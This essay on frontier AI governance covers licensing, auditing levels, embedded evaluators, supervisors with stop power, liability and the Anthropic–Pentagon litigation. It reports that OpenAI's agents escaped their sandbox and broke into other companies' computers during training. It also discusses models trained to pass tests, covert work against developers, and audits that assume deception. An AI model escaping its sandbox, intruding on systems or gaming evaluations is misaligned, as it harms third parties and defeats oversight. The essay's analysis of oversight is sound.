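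The American Constitution may require some of these safeguards. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether model weights count as speech, but argues that any system for licensing them should include free-speech protections anyway. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, concludes that recent rulings leave the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models. In 1965, the Supreme Court required film censors to decide quickly, go to court promptly and prove that a film was not protected speech. If courts applied that rule to weights, the government would have to prove that a model was dangerous, and an approval system would lose its main advantage.

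Londoño (2026) would prefer to rely on industry, and in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* praised a voluntary agreement between the White House and leading developers as in many ways a positive step toward self-regulation. But voluntary agreements leave the government's power to act against a company in place and undefined, as it was in June. A narrow approval law would therefore protect developers from officials, in addition to protecting the public from developers. Anthropic asked for such a law even as it took its models offline. It wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts."

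### Capacity and independence

A fair process is of little use if the agency cannot understand the models. Third Way puts CAISI's annual budget at $15 million, slightly more than Kornbluh does, but either figure is less than 1 percent of what the FDA spends on overseeing drugs. The comparison exaggerates the shortfall, because CAISI examines only a handful of developers while the FDA oversees thousands of products. But each frontier model can do many different things, and Third Way concludes that CAISI can't reliably and systematically assess the models' safety. The executive order gave the classified tests to the NSA, which has more hacking experts but also has a use for models that are good at hacking.

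Developers could easily afford to pay for their own regulation. Drug companies' fees already fund 65 percent of the FDA's work, according to a 2022 estimate cited by the AI Now Institute. But the FDA negotiates those fees with the industry every five years and reports to companies on how it spent the money and whether it met its deadlines, which the institute regards as a source of regulatory capture. Congress could reduce this risk by setting developers' fees in the statute, so that the agency wouldn't have to negotiate them with companies whose models it might need to block.

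Kornbluh cites the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau as a model for funding an AI agency independently. The bureau gets its money from the Federal Reserve rather than from annual votes in Congress. This protects an agency from legislators but not from its own leaders. In February 2025, the bureau's acting director, a Trump appointee, declined to request its next installment of funding.

Control over an agency's leaders matters more since the Supreme Court allowed the president to fire the heads of most independent agencies at will. In 1935, the Court had upheld a law that let presidents remove members of the Federal Trade Commission only for specific reasons, such as neglect of duty, and Congress gave the same protection to the leaders of many later agencies. Trump had already dismissed a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in June 2025, so even that agency, the strictest of the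 three models for AI regulation, is no longer insulated from the White House. The head of an AI agency who blocked a model from a company close to the president might be fired.

The democratic argument for the ruling is that voters can hold a president responsible for an agency only if the president controls it. But the ruling also makes a single approval agency riskier, because the president would effectively hold its veto. One response is to separate testing from the decision. Career scientists could be required to send their findings to Congress and a court at the same time as they send them to the agency's head. A president could still overrule the scientists, but there would be a record of it.

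Congress would also have to be unusually explicit about what the agency may do. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), which favors releasing frontier models only after the government can vouch for their safety, warns that this raises new questions of administrative law and free speech. Under a 2022 Supreme Court ruling, an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to decide matters of vast economic and political significance, and blocking a frontier model would probably qualify. Since 2024, courts have not had to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law. The AI Now Institute therefore recommends that Congress expressly authorize the agency to interpret unclear terms and fill in details. Otherwise, a developer could use lawsuits to delay each new rule until the models it covered were out of date.

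Few governments elsewhere have given their agencies this kind of power. Schwab and colleagues examined the rules for general-purpose AI in 20 jurisdictions, including the European Union, that have no frontier developer of their own. Sixteen had provisions in at least three of four areas: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. But only 22 percent of all the provisions were in binding law, and no jurisdiction outside the European Union required developers to have their models evaluated. Nearly all the bodies that evaluate AI lacked the power to act on their findings.

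An evaluator's lack of power can be an advantage, because developers may be more open with scientists who cannot punish them. A government with no frontier developer also has little else to offer in exchange for access. But that access lasts only as long as the developer is willing to give it. A country could keep its evaluators separate from its enforcers and still require them to report serious findings to an agency with the authority to act. Without such an agency, an evaluator that found a dangerous model could only ask the developer to withdraw it.

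## Independent auditors and evaluators

Most outsiders who examine frontier models work for private organizations and get access because a developer invites them. The White House Accord's promise of external audits has not changed that. The roles of auditor, embedded evaluator and supervisor are easy to confuse. An auditor checks a developer's claims against evidence and reports the result to people outside the company. An embedded evaluator works inside the company, with some of an employee's access, on questions the two sides have agreed. A supervisor would also work inside the company but could order it to stop. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, once had to correct people who took it for an auditor. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it explained that it had not meant to claim to have audited anything or provided meaningful oversight.

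### An audit from start to finish

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes how auditors with deep access to confidential information could check a frontier developer. If a developer promises in its safety framework not to use a new model internally until the model passes tests for dangerous hacking skills, an auditor would want to know whether the company keeps that promise.

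The auditor and the developer first agree on the scope. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover deliberate misuse, unintended behavior by AI systems, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to chatbots. They also want auditors to examine the whole company, because an auditor who assesses one product correctly can still misjudge the company's overall risk. The public chatbot might be safe while an internal model has weaker safeguards. The developer might loosen a filter after the test. A model that refuses a harmful request in a single conversation might still carry it out in pieces when it works as an agent. A company that protects its public service well might leave its model weights exposed.

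To check the promise about hacking tests, the auditor would need access to the test logs, the records of who approved internal use, and a version of the model without its safeguards, which shows the worst it could do. Developers have good reason to worry about leaks, so auditors might work on company premises with monitored devices, as outside teams do when they inspect a company's secrets before a merger. The auditor also needs some privacy, because a developer that can watch the tests can train its model to pass them. If the developer withholds something without an adequate reason, Brundage and colleagues think the auditor should count that against the developer, as financial auditors do.

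The auditor then gathers evidence. They might rerun a sample of the hacking tests, compare the test dates with when employees began using the model, and ask those employees whether managers ever made exceptions. Records of computing power might reveal a training run that nobody had mentioned.

An auditor should state how confident it is in each finding and what the finding assumes. The developer can correct factual errors but should not influence the conclusion. Because models change often, Brundage and colleagues want a finding to expire automatically once its assumptions stop holding. They propose reviewing a company's safety culture once or twice a year, examining each major release or incident separately, and using automated monitoring for anything that changes from day to day. The public would get a summary, while the board, the executives and in some cases regulators would get the full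 report.

An auditor has no power over what happens after reporting a problem. Audits would still help, because developers would often fix a problem before the report came out. If a developer refused, someone else would have to act on the finding, such as an insurer or a government agency deciding whether to buy the model. California's attorney general might have a case under the state's SB 53 if the auditor found that employees had used the model before it passed its tests, and if the attorney general learned of the finding.

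### How much an audit can prove

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) because two audits can reach the same conclusion but deserve very different amounts of trust. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor might conclude | What the auditor could miss | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | A few weeks to a few months; use of the model and some internal documents | Tests found no evidence that the model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
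| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months; samples of logs, computing records, staff interviews | The company's own test results hold up, and it followed its release procedure | Hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 (high) | Several years; all models and continuous monitoring | The company has no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion | Several million dollars a year |
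| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous; tamper-evident records and surprise inspections | The company is complying even if it is trying hard to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

The largest difference is between AAL-2 and AAL-3. At AAL-2, auditors collect their own evidence but still assume the company is not actively deceiving them. At AAL-4, they assume it might be deceiving them, as inspectors do under an arms control treaty. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. In January 2026, they thought AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027 if developers and funders soon invested heavily in the technology.

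AAL-1 is a low standard for a company whose main risks may arise before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests on a finished model could not have caught the break-ins by OpenAI's agents, which began much earlier in development. AAL-2 auditors would have had a better chance, because they read samples of training and testing logs. But OpenAI's engineers saw some of the same activity in May and misunderstood it, so outside auditors might not have done better.

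Cost is a weak reason to stay at the lowest level. The smallest developer that ARI's federal blueprint would cover spends $100 million a year on training, so a $1 million audit would add 1 percent to that. Finding enough qualified people is harder. Staff from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which all evaluate frontier models, contributed to *Frontier AI Auditing*, so some of the likely auditors helped write the proposed auditing standards.

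Under this plan, private auditors, commercial and nonprofit, would conduct most audits, because governments may lack the expertise and move too slowly. A nonprofit "auditor of auditors" would set standards, subject to the government's final approval, and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It would be modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 to oversee the auditors of American public companies. The government's role would grow at AAL-4, where auditors might need classified information and somebody would have to enforce the results.

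### Evaluators inside Anthropic

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic in September to giving embedded evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. The evaluators would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess both how it trains models and the finished products. Amodei sees this as the step that would make any later promise to slow down verifiable.

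METR's team started work in October, as Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Its six members use Anthropic's equipment and offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026) adds that they can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as the company's own risk assessment team, and that Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specializes in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture.

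The right to publish is new. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under older terms, which let Anthropic veto the whole review. Anthropic made no redactions, but the reviewers had seen only the company's internal risk report. Under the new terms, Anthropic can still remove non-public information, but METR can disclose the removal and whether its findings depended on the missing information.

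The first results came out on November 5 in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. That is a legitimate concern, and arguably a safety concern. But METR also reported that much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgment on points where another expert might disagree.

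METR has publicly disagreed with a company it reviewed. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. A company reviewing itself would have had little reason to publish that. But METR could not make Anthropic treat the threshold as crossed, and its review appeared nearly four months after the date it covered.

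Anthropic's criteria for independence rule out evaluators who hold its stock or depend on it financially or operationally. METR relies on donations, which supports its independence, but Accenture's is more doubtful because it also sells businesses help with adopting Anthropic's models. No law requires Anthropic to keep any of these evaluators. For now, METR's main protection is that dropping it after such a public commitment would embarrass Anthropic.

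### Evaluators inside OpenAI

Sam Altman promised on September 12 that OpenAI would do the same as Anthropic. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organizations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the program as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that Altman had offered.

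Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the clearest terms. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks from early December studying OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception. Its staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and can read the models' raw reasoning. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether they get it, and Transluce accepts that their access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves each member of the team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. It covers computing costs but pays Transluce nothing.

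Six Apollo Research staff will spend four months at OpenAI looking for signs that models covertly work against their developer, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the rules for Apollo's two public reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

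METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (a stage of training in which a model learns from scores on its work) and will set its own priorities within the agreed access. Goodfire analyzes the internal workings of models, but its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks much like a contractor. He welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. The terms support that conclusion, although Transluce and OpenAI intend to arrange broader access in early 2027.

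The most troubling restriction in Transluce's agreement bars it from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Outsiders know least about those models, and the break-ins of 2026 happened during internal training and tests. However, Transluce will give its complete findings to the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, and can take complaints about access directly to it. An outsider's unredacted evidence will therefore reach people with the power to order a stop, which is not true for most evaluators. It is doubtful that the committee would use that power, because the Foundation overlaps with the company's board.

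Outside testers have already found gaps in how developers monitor their own AI agents, so even limited access can be useful. But Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such evaluations may be of little use if their findings hardly influence a developer's decisions.

### A supervisor with the power to stop

Amodei cites bank supervision as a precedent for embedded evaluators. Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that bank supervisors have advantages that his plan leaves out. A bank cannot stop paying a supervisor it disagrees with. The supervisor can move from a question to a warning to an order, and everyone knows the sequence in advance. As a last resort, the supervisor can freeze a product or block a dividend.

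Rosenbacke and colleagues want a similar team inside every frontier developer, paid from the common fund they propose. A team member who found a problem would take it to a named senior person at the company, then to the board, then to an independent body, with a time limit at each step. One person could stop any action on a short, published list. That person would not report to the chief executive, and the company could not dismiss them. The list would cover training runs above a compute threshold, releases of models that pass a set level of capability, and any use of autonomous agents outside a sandbox (a closed test environment).

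OpenAI's agents escaped their sandbox without anyone's permission, so a supervisor's power to refuse permission would not have prevented the first escape. That power could have mattered afterward if the supervisor could also have kept the tests suspended until someone explained the strange activity.

A contract would create these powers, so developers could start without waiting for a legislature. Banks did something similar before statutory supervision began. When the United States had no central bank, New York's banks belonged to a clearing house that examined members when rumors spread about them, published what it found, and suspended or expelled those that failed.

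Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge that a contract could fail, because a developer facing a stop on years of work might withdraw, restructure itself or move the work to another country. They suggest that investors, insurers and cloud providers make supervision a condition of doing business. They also propose that the stops take effect only once a set number of developers have joined, so that the first company to sign is not penalized. They still expect that lasting supervision will need a law.

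The contract would also have to specify what evidence justifies a stop and give the developer a fast appeal. The supervisor could order a short emergency stop, which only the independent body could extend. Supervisors would also have to record their decisions not to act, because bank supervisors have often failed to use the powers they had. Switzerland's financial regulator expressed concerns about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but it never used the strongest one before the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

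The independent body that makes the final decision is the least convincing part of the plan. It would administer the fund, hear disputes and decide whether to extend a stop. But the paper describes a panel of five to seven people who judge whether companies have properly answered questions about who holds control. The panel would not evaluate models, and it could penalize companies only through publicity. It could not judge whether a training run was dangerous. It would need technical staff and a stronger mandate, or someone else would have to make the final decision, perhaps the senior officials who could order an emergency halt under ARI's blueprint. Supervisors inside the company could give those officials evidence.

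### Who chooses and pays the checker

In 2000, Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $52 million, more than half of it for consulting and other non-audit work. Andersen approved accounts that concealed the state of the company, and both firms collapsed. The Boeing 737 MAX is a similar warning, because the people who checked the aircraft on the government's behalf were Boeing employees.

These stories suggest that financial dependence corrupts auditors, but two disasters cannot show how often it happens or whether anything would fix it. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) provides the best evidence, from a two-year experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required many industrial plants to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Each plant chose and paid its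 own auditor, who knew that an unwelcome result could mean losing the customer.

The researchers randomly assigned about half of the experiment's 473 plants to a new system. These plants were assigned auditors at random instead of choosing their own, and a central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee. Independent technicians repeated the measurements at a random sample of plants soon after the audit. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

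Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, when the true figure was 59 percent. Many reported readings fell just under the limit. Auditors in the new system were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and were more honest under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from hiring better people. Plants in the new system also reduced their pollution by a modest 0.21 standard deviations on average, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

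This is strong evidence that auditors' incentives affect what they report. It cannot show which part of the reform mattered most, because the reform introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together. That matters because some parts would be much easier to copy in AI auditing than others.

Central payment would be the easiest of the Gujarat reforms to apply to frontier AI. Random assignment would help less than in Gujarat, which had many auditors and hundreds of plants, because frontier AI has only a few developers and a handful of capable evaluators. METR already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a blind spot in its methods could affect the checks on both. Repeat measurements would be the hardest to apply. A technician can put a probe in a chimney and get a number, but two competent teams may test the same model differently and disagree about what the results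 mean. A second team could still rerun some of the first team's tests and check whether it had reported them honestly.

The evaluators at OpenAI show another limit of payment reform. Transluce takes no money from the company, but it needs access to do its work, and OpenAI decides how much to give. An evaluator that hopes for broader access has a reason to be tactful. Paying it from a common fund would not remove that reason. A contract could help by guaranteeing access for several years and letting someone other than the developer settle disputes about it.

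Gujarat's regulator also had the power to close plants, and the heaviest polluters had the most to fear from a truthful report. Truthful audits would probably change AI developers' behavior less if nobody could act on the findings.

### Regulatory markets

In a regulatory market, the government licenses private regulators, and AI developers buy oversight from them. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, set out the idea in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). Each developer would have to choose a regulator but could switch to another. The regulators would compete on cost and quality, and might use AI to develop better ways of checking AI.

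In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes a voluntary version. A government commission would license private bodies with technical expertise and independence from the industry. Each would publish its own safety and security standards, certify developers that met them, and audit those developers once a year. In return, a certified developer would be protected from lawsuits over harm that others caused by misusing its models. It would lose this protection if it behaved recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence. It would remain liable for harm from its own internal use of a model, so certification would not have shielded OpenAI from claims over its agents' break-ins.

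Ball makes a serious case for private bodies, which could hire specialists and change their standards faster than an agency could. Several of them could try different approaches, perhaps with separate standards for open-weight models, so one bad rule would not bind the whole industry. He also wants to certify companies instead of individual models, since developers update models almost weekly. Because joining is optional, a scheme would lose customers if it required too much and offered too little in return.

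The obvious objection is that developers will shop for the most lenient verifier. Even if every verifier were honest, a developer that could try several in turn would need only one to make a mistake. Strict verifiers would lose customers to lenient ones.

Ball's answer is to make leniency risky for developers. If the commission found a verifier negligent, it could revoke the verifier's license, and every company the verifier had certified would lose its protection from lawsuits. A careful developer would therefore avoid a lax verifier, because it could lose its own protection if a rival certified by the same verifier caused a disaster.

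This might work with many verifiers of similar size. With so few frontier developers, most could end up using the same verifier, and the commission would hesitate to strip protection from nearly the whole industry at once. Accounting has had a similar problem. Andersen's collapse left only four large firms, and in 2005 American prosecutors settled with one of them, KPMG, over fraudulent tax shelters instead of putting it on trial. Revocation would also come after the harm, when the victims of misuse had already lost their right to sue the developer. Ball would accept weaker versions of the shield, such as one that covers only incidents below a certain size, and such a limit seems essential for catastrophic risks.

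California passed a law in September 2026 for certifying independent verification organizations. Certification can keep out verifiers who are incompetent or have an obvious conflict of interest. But Gujarat's auditors were already officially accredited before the experiment, and they still failed to report most violations. A state that certifies verifiers could also assign them to developers itself and recheck a sample of their work. Verifiers would then no longer need to please the companies they examine, and they could still compete to invent better tests.

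## Courts as a check on companies and on governments

Courts are among the few outside bodies that can act on a problem an auditor finds. They can make a developer pay for harm, order it to stop doing something, or cancel a government's unlawful action against it. But judges cannot start a case themselves. Someone who has both evidence and a legal right to sue must bring it.

### Paying for harm

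Most claims over accidental harm from AI would fall under tort law, which requires people who wrong others to compensate them. The usual claim is negligence, and a plaintiff has to prove four things:

1. **Duty:** the developer owed the plaintiff a duty of care.
2. **Breach:** the developer took less care than a reasonable person would have taken.
3. **Causation:** the lack of care caused the harm.
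4. **Damage:** the plaintiff suffered a kind of harm that courts compensate.

As the AI governance group Fathom explains, a company can take risks without being negligent, as long as the risks are reasonable.

If Hugging Face sued OpenAI over the break-ins of 2026, causation might be fairly easy to prove, because computer logs could connect the agents to the damage. Breach would be harder to prove for the first intrusion, which OpenAI might not have foreseen, than for anything that happened after OpenAI saw signs of trouble and restarted the tests. Duty could also be an obstacle, since courts are often reluctant to award damages for negligence when nobody was hurt and nothing was physically broken. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that courts extend the duty of care to economic and emotional injury when a model behaves much like a person committing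 a serious wrong. Breaking into another company's computers would seem to be such a wrong.

A developer cannot excuse poor testing by pointing out that its rivals test no better. In a 1932 case, tugboat owners had to pay for barges lost in a storm because their tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though few other tugs carried them. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) applies the same principle to AI. Because American courts look at reasonable practice and not just common practice, a voluntary standard such as the federal government's AI Risk Management Framework can count against a developer that ignores it, and so could the developer's own published safety framework.

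But reasonable care is hard to define when nobody knows which precautions work. The alternative is strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. Courts already apply this rule to abnormally dangerous activities. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger, and argues that developing frontier AI is similar. Under strict liability, a judge doesn't have to identify the precaution the developer should have taken. A post for the Institute for Law & AI adds that governments would not have to settle in advance how dangerous AI is, because developers would have a financial reason to use their own expertise.

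Critics fear that strict liability would lead developers to withhold useful products. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* lists technologies that have needed legal protection from lawsuits, including COVID vaccines, rocket launches and cell phone towers. Software has mostly escaped liability, and the article warns that losing this freedom could halt its growth. The concern is strongest for ordinary uses. A developer receives only a small part of the benefit when its model helps a doctor, so it might stop offering medical advice if it had to pay for every mistake. The concern is much weaker for an agent that breaks into a stranger's computers, because this has no comparable benefit. Strict liability could therefore apply to a short list of extreme or autonomous harms, with negligence covering the rest.

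### Damages for disasters that have not happened

Neither rule works well for the largest risks. Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes so large that nobody could compensate the victims. A developer concerned only with its liability has little reason to prevent them. Weil proposes that when a developer causes a smaller harm, courts add punitive damages to reflect the uninsurable catastrophe that the same conduct could have caused.

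Suppose, as a simplified case, that releasing a model has probability *p* of causing a catastrophe with harm *H*, and probability *q* of causing a smaller incident whose victims can sue. Punitive damages after the smaller incident would have to be *pH*/*q* for the developer to bear the full expected cost of the catastrophe.

Suppose, for illustration, that *p* is 1 in 100,000 and *H* is $10 trillion. The expected cost of the catastrophe is then $100 million. If a smaller incident, such as a $10 million attack on a hospital network, had a 1-in-20 chance of happening and did happen, the court would award $10 million in compensation plus 20 times $100 million, or $2 billion, in punitive damages.

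Suppose a $40 million safeguard would halve both risks. If courts awarded only compensation, the safeguard would reduce the developer's expected legal costs by $250,000, so a purely commercial developer would not buy it. With punitive damages, it would reduce those costs by about $50 million and would be worth buying.

A developer could game this formula by preventing the small incidents and ignoring the large risk. If it cut the chance of a hospital attack to 1 in 100 but did nothing about the catastrophe, and the award stayed at $2 billion, its expected punitive damages would fall from $100 million to $20 million. Weil acknowledges this problem in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, and he would make the award depend heavily on how much preventing the smaller harm also reduces the uninsurable risk. Punitive damages would then be far higher for an agent that escaped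 its developer's control than for a chatbot that gave bad tax advice.

Current American law would not allow the $2 billion award. Courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court has held that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation will be constitutional. This one is 200 times the compensation. A legislature could authorize larger awards, but the Court might still strike them down.

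The proposal answers the complaint that nobody can sue after an extreme catastrophe, but only if a smaller incident comes first. A model that behaved well until it caused such a catastrophe would never lead to an award of damages.

Developers may also be unable to pay. If the chance of catastrophe in the example were 1 in 100, the formula would require $2 trillion in punitive damages, which is more than Anthropic's expected market value. A company can't lose more than it has, so beyond that point a greater risk doesn't increase the penalty. To address this, Weil proposes in the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* that developers be required to carry liability insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities. An insurer would want to inspect the model first and could refuse to cover it, which would give a private company a veto, although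 no insurer could pay $2 trillion either.

Causation is the third difficulty. Someone who builds a weapon with help from AI may have used several models as well as textbooks, and the developers hold most of the records. Ramakrishnan suggests borrowing a rule from product liability that lets a jury infer a defect from the way a product failed, without identifying the exact flaw. This would help when a model misbehaves, but less when a criminal misuses a model that works as designed. A jury would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, and experts' estimates differ enormously. Raising the estimate from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 would raise the award from $2 billion to $20 billion.

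These problems make liability a poor substitute for regulation. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argued in Lawfare that tort law should play a supporting role. They worry that one developer's carelessness could spread, because competition gives its rivals less reason to be careful. Weil (2024) replied in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability most directly addresses the central problem, that developers put other people at risk. Amodei wants both regulation and liability. He would keep existing fault-based liability and would not let developers escape it merely by complying with AI regulations. Mowshowitz agrees that liability is vital but not enough on its own.

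Amodei's position on regulation is the most convincing of these, though a fault-based rule would also cost Anthropic less than strict liability. Even under an imperfect liability system, a lawsuit over a small incident may reveal evidence that regulators never saw, because the plaintiff can demand internal documents and question employees under oath.

### Ordering a developer to stop

A court can also issue an injunction, an order to do something or stop doing it. Judges can fine or even jail people who disobey. Injunctions are the courts' version of stop power, and in principle they could apply to training an AI model as well as releasing it.

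To get an injunction from a federal court, a plaintiff first needs standing, which means an actual or imminent injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. In 2008, two men sued in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because they feared it might create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. An appeals court ruled against them in 2010 because a speculative fear of future harm does not give a plaintiff standing. Someone who sued to prevent an AI catastrophe would probably lack standing too, unless they could point to a specific and fairly immediate danger.

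A plaintiff with standing can ask for a preliminary injunction, which lasts until the court decides the case. The plaintiff must show that they are likely to win and likely to suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, that the balance of hardships favors them, and that the order would be in the public interest. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out a similar test for a permanent injunction, which applies after the plaintiff has won. The plaintiff must show an irreparable injury that money cannot adequately compensate, and the court again considers hardship and the public interest.

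Many harms from AI would be irreparable, including deaths and the publication of a dangerous model's weights. But in a 2008 case about the effect of Navy sonar on whales, the Supreme Court held that a preliminary injunction requires irreparable harm to be likely, not merely possible. It would be hard to call a catastrophe likely if it had a 1 percent chance of happening, even though that risk might matter more than a certain but minor injury.

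Legislatures can make a judge's decision easier by requiring specific steps before a risky project begins. In 1984, a federal judge stopped University of California scientists from spraying potato plants with genetically modified bacteria meant to protect them from frost. The judge didn't have to find that the bacteria were dangerous, because the government had approved the experiment without a proper environmental review. An appeals court upheld the order blocking the experiment in 1985, and field tests went ahead in 1987. Similarly, if a law required developers to complete certain tests before training or releasing a model, a judge could stop a developer that had skipped them without deciding how dangerous the model was.

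State attorneys general are often better placed than private citizens to ask for such an order. They sue on behalf of the public, usually in state courts, where the federal rules on standing do not apply. Consumer protection and public nuisance laws let them seek injunctions as well as money. They would still have to connect a model to a violation of one of these laws, neither of which was written for risky training runs.

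### OpenAI and charity law

Attorneys general have an additional power over OpenAI because it began as a charity, and a charity must use its assets for its stated purpose. The public benefits from that purpose, but no member of the public owns the assets, and most donors cannot sue over how a charity spends their gifts. The law therefore relies mainly on attorneys general to protect the assets.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware set conditions on OpenAI's restructuring without going to trial. OpenAI had good reason to accept them, because the attorneys general could have asked a court to block the restructuring, and a long lawsuit would have left investors unsure of what they owned.

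Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI and one of its early donors, sued OpenAI and its leaders in 2024, alleging that they had abandoned the charitable purpose his donations had supported. In March 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to halt OpenAI's restructuring because Musk had not shown that he was likely to win, but she offered him an early trial. In May 2026, a jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted its finding, so the trial ended without a decision on whether OpenAI had abandoned its charitable purpose.

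The attorneys general achieved more than Musk, partly because they could negotiate before the restructuring took effect. Musk also runs a rival developer, xAI, so he had a commercial reason to want OpenAI to fail. But a private lawsuit has an advantage over a negotiation because witnesses testify in public.

Charity law would do little to restrain the other developers, which are ordinary businesses or, like Anthropic, public benefit corporations. Delaware allows only stockholders with a minimum holding to sue a public benefit corporation for neglecting its public purpose. People whom Anthropic's models might harm cannot bring such a case unless they own enough of its stock.

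### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Courts can protect developers as well as restrain them. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic that it must allow the military "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not anticipate the mass surveillance AI makes possible.

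On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to lift its restrictions on the use of Claude. If it refused, he would label the company a supply-chain risk or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without them. Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company.

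The Pentagon formalized the designation on March 3 under two laws. The older one concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The other, from 2018, concerns the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" information technology. Congress assigned challenges under the 2018 law to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic sued there as well as in California on March 9.

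The two courts reached opposite decisions on whether to suspend the government's actions while the cases continued. In California, Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction on March 26. On April 8, the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the other designation, although it thought Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that that court weighed one company's financial losses against the prospect of judges managing how the military obtains AI during a conflict.

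Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. She also found that the designation was arbitrary and that Anthropic did not fit the older law's definition of a risk. However, she rejected the company's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional authority, and she noted that the Pentagon could still choose another supplier.

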